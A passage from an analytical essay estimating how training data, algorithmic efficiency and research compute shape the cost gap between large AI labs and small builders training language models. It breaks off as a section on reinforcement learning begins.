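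Books and newspapers cost more. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on print books it had bought and scanned, but could not lawfully build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle claims over roughly 500,000 pirated books, about 3,000 dollars each. At 125,000 tokens a book, they contain some 60 billion tokens, not much more than a thousand-dollar training run needs. The sum was compensation, and a licence negotiated in advance would probably cost less. For news, Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times 20 to 25 million dollars a year. A large programme can afford several such deals, but just one would cost hundreds of times a small builder's entire budget.

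Companies with popular products also have data from their users. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging applications each hold about a quadrillion tokens, several times the usable public web. They doubt that this text is as useful as its volume suggests, because much of it is low quality, using it would violate its writers' privacy, and rival companies each control only part of it.

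Paying people to write at this scale is impractical. In the same paper's example, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Companies therefore hire experts for post-training, where a few thousand good solutions to hard problems can matter. They also commission training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software projects in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. Token counts are a poor measure of these environments' value, because the model produces the text and the developer pays for the task and the scoring.

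### What a state could add

A government can open archives that no company has, such as national libraries, court records and public broadcasting. For the most capable English-language models, the extra volume would be modest. Ten million books would come to 1.25 trillion tokens, about 3 per cent of what the billion-dollar run needs.

The same archives could matter much more in other languages and specialised fields. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine among the areas where data is scarcest. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that a standard web collection yields on the order of 100 million tokens after filtering for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A library that scanned 100,000 books in such a language would have 12.5 billion tokens, over a hundred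 times as many. By the 20-to-1 rule, that is only enough text for a 100-dollar training run, so a small builder could use all of it if the state gave her access.

States also write copyright law. Japan, for instance, amended its law in 2018 to permit most computer analysis of copyrighted works. Such a change helps every AI developer in the country, especially those who could not have negotiated licences.

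### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for one pass over 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size for four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher.

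They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. With U different tokens and R repetitions after the first pass, it is approximately

D′ = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Training on the same text four times is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much new text, and sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much. No number of passes can raise this above 16 times.

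Later work suggests that this is too generous. In the formula, repetition can never do harm, yet *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the loss of a model with 300 million parameters eventually rose as it reread 200 million tokens. The model had begun to overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of its ability to predict other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this and left most such runs out of their fit. Their data is also quite noisy. *Practical Scaling Laws* calls it the only public set of its kind and notes that 214 of its 232 combinations of model size, text and passes rest on a single run.

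Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text, so that they could read the value of repetition from measurements instead of inferring it from a formula. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After that the value fell faster than Muennighoff's formula implies. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after

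2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D counts repeated tokens as well. That is four to five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, whereas the older formula implies about 25. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The main experiments used models with at most 361 million parameters, which is a small builder's scale, and the numbers may differ for larger models. But the first few passes look cheap in both studies, and the claim that sixteen are worthwhile now looks doubtful.

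Chai and Xiong found that training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next does much more damage than going through the whole collection before repeating any of it.

With a fixed collection of text, extra compute eventually stops improving the model. In Chai and Xiong's fit, half a billion tokens support a model of at most 164 million parameters trained for about five passes, and a larger model or more passes would raise the loss. That run takes 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs roughly five dollars. A company with a billion dollars and the same tokens could do little better with the same method, though it could start from a model already trained on other text. Techniques that discourage overfitting would move the limit for individuals and companies alike.

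### When public text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues estimate both the supply of public text and the demand for it. They calculate the supply from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimate 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assume that 10 to 40 per cent of this text is good enough to use and that repeating it in training multiplies its value three to five times. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same study, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

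They project demand by combining the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, with a projection from compute that uses the square-root formula above. Supply and demand meet between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, when one training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers use five times the rule's number of tokens per parameter, they meet a year earlier.

Muennighoff and colleagues report that an earlier version of the forecast had high-quality English text running out by 2024. Since then, researchers have found that models trained on well-filtered web pages can outperform those trained on hand-picked sources, which makes far more text usable.

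The demand side looks accurate so far. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 2.4 times as many, 36 trillion, a year later, though Qwen3's total includes synthetic text. If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, the 20-to-1 rule implies almost 60 trillion tokens. Reaching 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 50 times as much compute, or about two and a half years at the recent fivefold annual growth, which points to early 2029. At five times the recommended ratio, developers would reach the limit in late 2027. Both dates assume that developers use all the compute for pre-training, and would be later if much of it went into post-training.

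The largest training runs probably already need about as much good text as Common Crawl offers for free, which is 13 to 52 trillion tokens if 10 to 40 per cent of the archive is usable. Large programmes therefore now have to pay for additional text or produce it, while a thousand-dollar builder needs less than 1 per cent of the free supply. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes a stronger claim by Elon Musk, that AI training has exhausted all human data, and a similar one by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and disputes both. Taken literally, Musk's claim does not fit the estimates above.

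### Text that models write

Synthetic text has become the main way to increase the supply of training text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says the data company DatologyAI produced over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee. About 6.5 trillion of these were web text that a model had rephrased. Arcee combined the synthetic text with other material in a 20-trillion-token collection and trained the model on 17 trillion of those tokens.

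Rephrasing adds few facts, but it can make the facts on a messy page easier to learn. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested which formats work best. For each experiment, they had small models rewrite about 10 billion tokens of web text in a format such as a worked mathematics problem or a table with a question. They then mixed the result with an equal amount of original text and trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The average score over 12 benchmarks was 15.3 with the mathematics format and 13.8 with the best ordinary web collection they tried.

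A bigger model did not write better training text. In the mathematics format, training on text from a 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for text from a 27-billion-parameter model. The result roughly held when the models being trained had up to 6.2 billion parameters, although one complicated rewriting instruction needed a 4-billion-parameter model to write the text. This removes an advantage that a large programme might have had over small builders. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating it took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3,300 dollars at the price per FLOP used so far. The real cost was probably several times higher, because the model also had to process the source pages and chips are less efficient at generating text than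 at training. Even then, it would fall within the upper half of a small builder's range.

Finding the recipe costs more than using it because the team needed dozens of trial runs, each of which used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost about 300 dollars. The team published the prompts, code and text, so others don't have to repeat the search.

Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on synthetic text from other models lose the variety of human writing, and that mixing in human text reduces the problem. They find synthetic text most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output and discard errors. In these fields, a company that can afford to generate a hundred solutions and keep the one that passes has an advantage, even when inexpensive models can generate the text. Training on the answers of a much stronger model is a different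 practice that depends on access to that model.

### Better text in place of more compute

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a free program for training small chat models. Its public leaderboard records how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from many benchmarks. In February 2026 the record was 2.76 hours. On 4 March, a run that switched the training data to NVIDIA ClimbMix cut it to 2.02 hours. At nanochat's price of 24 dollars an hour for the eight chips, the cost dropped from 66 to 48 dollars.

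The older run scored 0.2602 and the newer one 0.2571, against a target of 0.2565, so the older run trained for longer than it needed to, and part of the saving may come from the newer run stopping closer to the target. Still, Karpathy named the dataset as the main reason for the speed-up, in a post relayed by Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Nanochat Hits 2-Hour GPT-2 Training on 8x H100* (2026). The previous dataset, FineWeb-Edu, was already carefully filtered, so switching from unfiltered pages would probably have saved more.

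*Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's researchers made ClimbMix. They grouped similar documents, trained small models on different mixtures of the groups, and used the models' scores to decide which mixtures to try next. A model with 350 million parameters trained on the final mixture averaged 54.8 per cent on reasoning tests, compared with 52.2 per cent for one trained on a random mixture.

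A small builder can use the resulting dataset without paying for the search that produced it. Taken at face value, the change of dataset was equivalent to having 1.37 times the compute. That is a useful saving on a 66-dollar run but tiny compared with a million-fold gap in compute. A large programme can apply the same methods to text that nobody else has, and it does not have to release the result.

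Comparisons between developers suggest that such private advantages are substantial. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models by training compute and by score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Every major developer used compute more efficiently than the small developers did, by factors ranging from 2.3 at DeepSeek to 60 at Microsoft. These estimates do not separate the effect of good data from that of good engineering or of using stronger models as teachers. They also rest on one exam-style benchmark, which favours developers who train on textbook-like material. At the frontier, where every large developer has good data, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute.

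Small builders therefore depend on what better-funded organisations choose to publish. NVIDIA and Hugging Face have commercial reasons to keep publishing, since NVIDIA sells the chips that people train on and Hugging Face hosts the models they produce, but neither is obliged to. An open collection that is good enough for a two-hour run may also lack the expert solutions and training environments that a more ambitious model needs.

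## Algorithmic efficiency: how training gets cheaper, and for whom

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At the 2019 rental price of 8 dollars per chip-hour, that comes to about 43,000 dollars. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a nanochat model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2. The training took 3.04 hours on eight rented H100s and cost 73 dollars. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he calculates that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

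The saving comes partly from using fewer operations and partly from paying less for each one. Karpathy's run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and estimates of GPT-2's training compute range from 2.3 to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The number of operations so fell 53- to 115-fold, and a 5- to 11-fold fall in the price of each operation accounts for the rest of the saving. Better methods and better training text therefore cut the compute required by a factor of 1.8 to 2 each year, while the price of each operation fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 each year.

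### What Karpathy changed

Karpathy started from a plain Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Each layer of a Transformer compares a token with the tokens before it, a step called attention. Karpathy limited this comparison to the last 1,024 tokens in three out of every four layers, which saved computation without hurting quality. He added about 150 million parameters that the model looks up rather than multiplies by, so they add almost no FLOP. He also replaced most of the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, with a newer one named Muon. Faster attention software shortened the run further by using the chips more efficiently.

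nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists the improvements that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost at 24 dollars an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | 73 dollars | starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 70 dollars | less precise, 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 66 dollars | twice as much text per training step |
| 4 March | 2.02 | 48 dollars | the change of dataset |
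| 9 March | 1.80 | 43 dollars | changes found by an automated research program |

By early June, the training record was 1.65 hours, or 40 dollars, according to *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), a machine-written summary of one user's training run. That cost is about a thousandth of GPT-2's.

The automated program behind the March record tested its changes on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to one with 24 layers. A 12-layer run takes about five minutes, so a small builder can test an idea for 2 dollars. But the result may not hold for a larger model. Karpathy had chosen the original amount of text per training step using a 12-layer model, and it turned out to be half of what a 26-layer model needed. Scores also vary by chance. He repeated the 4 March run seven times with identical settings, and three of the models scored below GPT-2.

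Many of the ideas came from modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up that works out to roughly 6.5-fold a year. So small builders can invent methods as well as copy them. But the contestants tune everything to one small model and one target, and METR warns that training at this size probably looks very different from what matters above 100 billion parameters. Karpathy found that some of the contest's tricks did not work even in nanochat.

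### How weak a GPT-2-level model is

The *nanochat* documentation compares talking to such a model with talking to a kindergartener. In an October 2025 blog post, also titled *nanochat*, the programmer Simon Willison described trying an earlier $100 version that was somewhat weaker than GPT-2. When he asked it about dogs, it replied in fluent English that it was a veterinary doctor who had worked with more than 1,000 of them.

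Grok 4's training run used more than ten million times as much compute as Karpathy's. The nanochat records are good evidence about capability per dollar, but only at one low, fixed level of capability. They don't show that the price of a useful model has fallen at the same rate, and they provide almost no evidence about who can build the best model.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare compute savings across methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. If the new method needs a tenth as much, the gain is 10. A run's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain since some reference date.

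In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that the compute required to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such a figure depends heavily on the level of performance chosen as the target. The old method could have reached an easy target with slightly more compute, so the new method looks like a small improvement, but the old method might have needed vastly more compute to reach a hard target, which makes the improvement look large.

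For language models, the usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The team put time into the Chinchilla formula by replacing the parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow each year:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are growth rates that the team estimated from hundreds of published models. Each year, a developer can shrink N by a factor of e^g and D by a factor of e^h and still reach the same loss. Since compute is 6ND, it falls by a factor of e^(g+h). The team's best estimate was that the compute needed halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. They estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

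Anson Ho, who led that work, and others published a second estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated a 6-fold gain per year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Two other methods in the paper gave 10-fold and 20-fold gains.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. For each of 13 levels on the benchmark index of the firm Artificial Analysis, he listed the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to the list. The median line implied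 a 16-fold efficiency gain a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most implied a 57-fold gain. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training. Scher's figures also include post-training improvements and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. He argues that excluding distillation would be unprincipled, because developers who are catching up will in practice use existing models to help train new ones. Including it is reasonable for measuring how fast a capability spreads, but it overstates the rate of efficiency gains for someone who wants to train a model without help from a large programme.

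Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, also make recent efficiency gains look larger than they are. Scher checks his result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a gain of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it writes so much more text per answer that it costs more to run than the larger one, so some of the cost has moved from training to inference.

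Scher's estimates are also noisy, with rates for individual levels ranging from 2 to 30,000 a year. One critic, commenting on the post, suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic also thought the method unreliable, because its results varied widely and seemed to depend on choices that should not matter much. He expected it to overestimate progress, partly because developers are more likely to have trained later models to do well on the benchmarks. Yet when asked to forecast how far the compute needed for one particular score would fall in a year, he said roughly 13-fold, compared with Scher's 20-fold.

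In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that the statistical model behind his estimates assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false and could bias the result substantially in either direction. His current guess is that efficiency across all stages of training combined improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He also finds this guess hard to reconcile with the designs of actual models. Tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different.

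A controlled experiment avoids many of these problems, but only at a small scale. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models from scratch on the combinations, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 20 dollars' worth of compute, per run. Over the six years, better text gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so the result seems hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the improvements are mostly independent.

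They offer several reasons why their rate is so far below Ho's. They used representative recipes instead of the best ones, left out synthetic text and tested only on easy questions. They also suspect that some improvements help only in larger runs.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, in which they removed a component or restored an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They then included other researchers' estimates for three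 things they had not tested: better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. This raised the total to 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained in the 2024 estimate of 22,000.

Their explanation is that the value of some methods depends on the size of the run. Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^−p with the old method and b × C^−q with the new one. Finding the compute at which the new method matches the old gives a compute-equivalent gain of

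f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

When p and q are equal, the gain doesn't depend on the budget C, so it is the same for everybody. When q is larger, the new method's loss falls more steeply and the gain grows with the budget.

To measure the slopes, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, so it tends to lose track of much earlier text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes larger runs. A modern Transformer and one with 2017 components had almost the same slope, so the many refinements since then help small and large runs about equally.

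Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, implies a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers. Moving from Kaplan's split between model size and text to Chinchilla's adds a factor of 3.7, and all other changes add a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. The team concludes that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets.

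The evidence for this is thin. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. Ho, writing about an earlier version of the paper, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's slope would greatly change the result. Few people have looked for the best way to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The direction is still plausible, because a separate study of speech models had also found steeper slopes for Transformers.

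Even if the extrapolation is right, it matters less to today's small builder than it may seem. A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP costs 2 cents. The "large" run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where most of the gains appear, now costs about 26,000 dollars, which a small builder could afford. A builder with 1,000 dollars falls between the two, much closer to the larger run on a logarithmic scale, and already gets most of the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs. She would miss any newer method whose benefits begin at 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP. She would also have trouble discovering one, because it would look unimpressive in every experiment she could afford.

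Patel and Han suggest that model improvements help large programmes in a way that compute-equivalent gain does not capture. In their view, the main achievement of recent work on model design was to make enormous training runs possible. Training on thousands of chips can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many of the best-known innovations fix those faults. Careful selection of text, however, may help small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on low-quality text. If they are right, small builders gain most from published text collections and least from the engineering that large programmes value.

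Gains that depend on scale also make it hard to give a single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger models of one modern design, adding compute but inventing nothing new. Her efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

### How much belongs to the developer

Published methods are open to everyone, but companies also keep some to themselves. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two in their comparison of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

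ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's MMLU-Pro score after a correction for guessing, and C its training compute. The left-hand side, the log-odds, turns the S-curve of scores into a straight line. They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would lift a model from 50 per cent to 69.

Dividing any of the other terms by β and raising 10 to the result gives a compute-equivalent gain. The period term was 0.69 higher for the latest models than for the earliest, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is 7.5, so the whole field became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, not far from Ho's 2024 figure. By the developer terms, the most efficient developer was 61 times as efficient as a typical small one. Among models from the same company, after allowing for date and compute, those at the 90th percentile were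 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the spread was 186-fold.

A 41-fold spread within one company suggests that skill and secrets explain only part of the variation. Some of it must come from specialisation, experiments and luck, and some from errors in the data. The estimates are also least certain for the comparisons of most interest. OpenAI's term is equivalent to a factor of about 10, but its standard error is nearly as large as the term, so the data cannot rule out that OpenAI has no advantage over small developers at equal compute.

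The finding that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance applies only to the best models, and the figure is the share of their predicted score that comes from the compute term. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. The share for the best models rose from 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B in 2023 to 88 per cent for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, so efficiency has not replaced scale in reaching the highest capability.

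That comparison depends on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times the figure for Grok 4, the largest known training run. The estimate is probably much too high, but even if GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute would still account for nearly 90 per cent of the improvement since Llama 2 70B under the same equation. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that outside source, and scale remained the main factor.

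A more serious limit is that the analysis stops at March 2025 and excludes reasoning models. Ho and a co-author have estimated that the shift to reasoning improved results on some tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. When Mertens and colleagues added ten early reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. MMLU-Pro also consists of separate questions, so a model's score may reveal little about how well it handles long tasks.

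Small builders are far better placed below the frontier. The least compute a major developer used to reach a corrected score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold in the period covered, from about 250,000 dollars' worth to 5,000. Mertens and colleagues put the fall at close to 8,000-fold when small developers are included. If the starting point was the same, the cheapest such model took about 30 dollars of compute, less than a nanochat run. That model probably relied heavily on a stronger teacher or on training text that resembled the test, and the study's compute figures include neither kind of help.

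### How long until 1,000 dollars buys a billion-dollar run

A billion dollars is a million times 1,000 dollars. If the cost of reaching a given performance falls by a factor r each year, the number of years until the smaller sum is enough is

t = ln(1,000,000) / ln(r) = 13.8 / ln(r)

The rates in the table combine an estimate of algorithmic progress with a 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware, in line with Moore's law. The exception is nanochat, whose record already includes the effect of cheaper chips.

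| Basis | Fall in cost per year | Years | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone | 1.4-fold | 41 | methods and text stop improving |
| Patel and Han | 2.2-fold | 18 | gains measured in 20-dollar runs hold for larger ones |
| nanochat | 2.5-fold | 15 | frontier capability gets cheaper as fast as GPT-2's did |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3.9-fold | 10 | the pre-training trend of 2012 to 2023 continues at every scale |
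| Ho and others (December 2025) | 8.4-fold | 6.5 | recent progress on benchmarks continues |
| MIRI, median | 22-fold | 4.4 | stronger models remain available as teachers |
| MIRI, weighted average | 80-fold | 3.2 | the same, and the levels Scher trusts most are typical |

These are the times needed to match a run that a large programme can pay for today, and the frontier will have advanced by then. They cover only the final training run.

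The faster rows require very large gains from better methods. At MIRI's median rate, hardware would improve about 4.5-fold in the 4.4 years, so 1,000 dollars would buy 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Better methods would have to cut the compute needed to match Grok 4 by a factor of more than 200,000, and by the 20-to-1 rule the matching model would have about 4 billion parameters. In the seven years since GPT-2, the compute needed to match it has fallen at most about 115-fold. Epoch AI observed faster progress on harder targets, but the difference between 115 and 200,000 is very large.

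The 10-year row may also be too optimistic. It requires a gain of about 33,000-fold in a run of 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, gains of that size have so far come mostly from methods that developers were also scaling up, so a builder who stays small would gain less than the trend suggests. For someone who trains from scratch, 10 to 15 years seems to me more believable than 3 to 5, and it could take longer if chip prices keep rising as they did in 2026.

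## Compute beyond the final training run

The forecast that today's billion-dollar training run may cost 1,000 dollars in 10 to 15 years compares only single runs. A large programme also uses compute to prepare for the final run. Its researchers train small models to compare ideas, abandon runs that fail, use other models to write training text, and train some models that they never release. The company then uses more compute to run the finished model for customers and its own staff.

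Anthropic's IPO filing shows how one large programme divides its compute. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the second and third rows are the publication's own estimates.

| Use of compute, first half of 2026 | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most 0.64 | 7% |
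| Training, research and internal use | at least 5.93 | 66% |
| Total | 8.95 | 100% |

Customers paid Anthropic 16.3 billion dollars in the same six months, which covered the cost of both serving them and the research. A small builder whose model earns nothing pays for every experiment herself. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 433 million dollars in the whole of 2023 to nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

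### The final run's share of research spending

The filing does not separate final training runs from the research behind them. Denain and Wu estimated that split for three companies in a comparison Epoch AI published in March 2026. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Company | R&D compute in a year | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final run |
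|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 5 billion dollars | 9.6% | 480 million dollars | 9.40 dollars |
| MiniMax | 141 million dollars | 22.6% | 32 million dollars | 3.40 dollars |
| Z.ai | 216 million dollars | 12.3% | 27 million dollars | 7.10 dollars |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of each released model, including both pre-training and post-training. They calculated how many chip-hours each model needed and what those hours would cost to rent. They matched a year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's compute some months before release. Because they did not know the exact utilisation or rental price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

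The resulting error bars are wide. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, for example, may have cost anywhere from 5 to 51 million dollars to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers final runs' share of MiniMax's spending to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Final runs also account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people fix bugs or wait for the next job. These caveats do not change the main finding that most of the money is spent on things other than final training runs.

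A company that spent $1 billion on its final run and divided its budget as OpenAI did in 2024 would spend about $10 billion on R&D compute in total. A small builder who follows a published recipe can put her whole $1,000 into one run. The company would therefore spend a million times as much as she does on the final run, and ten million times as much in total. How much that extra factor of ten helps the company depends on how much of what it learns stays private.

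### DeepSeek's 6 million dollars

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous partly for a claim that training its V3 model had cost less than 6 million dollars. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, to turn V3's base model into the reasoning model R1-Zero, and that this was 3.75 per cent of the pre-training compute. Pre-training therefore took about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost 5.3 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour, consistent with the claim.

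So the claimed figure is believable as the rental price of the final run, but it leaves almost nothing for experiments. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of R&D compute as those of OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, the full compute bill was between 23 and 55 million dollars, before salaries. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek has not published the accounts needed to check it. Epoch AI likewise considers many claims about how cheap R1 was, the model DeepSeek released after V3, to be overstated. It estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which comes to 8 million dollars at the price per FLOP used so far.

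Six million dollars is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run knowing in advance that it works, but not of what it costs to reach that point. It is already 60 times the top of a small builder's range.

### Can followers skip the experiments?

A company behind the frontier can read papers, hire people who know what worked, or simply learn that something is possible, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 per cent does not. Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

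Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such borrowing could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. In its best example, a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed little. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, several other developers had produced their own, some with several times less training compute.

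Epoch AI still doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. The follower needs time to work out what the leader did and then perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader advances in the meantime. Large programmes also copy openly published methods, and a method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap at tenfold. This limit matters more for a small builder, whose gap is a million-fold or more. Copying can spare her the search for new methods, which in most cases she could not have afforded, but she can copy only what others have already shown to work, and she gets it later than they do.

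### Reinforcement learning step by step

Post-training now includes reinforcement learning, which uses a great deal of compute. The developer has the model attempt a problem, scores the attempt, and changes the parameters so that successful attempts become more likely.

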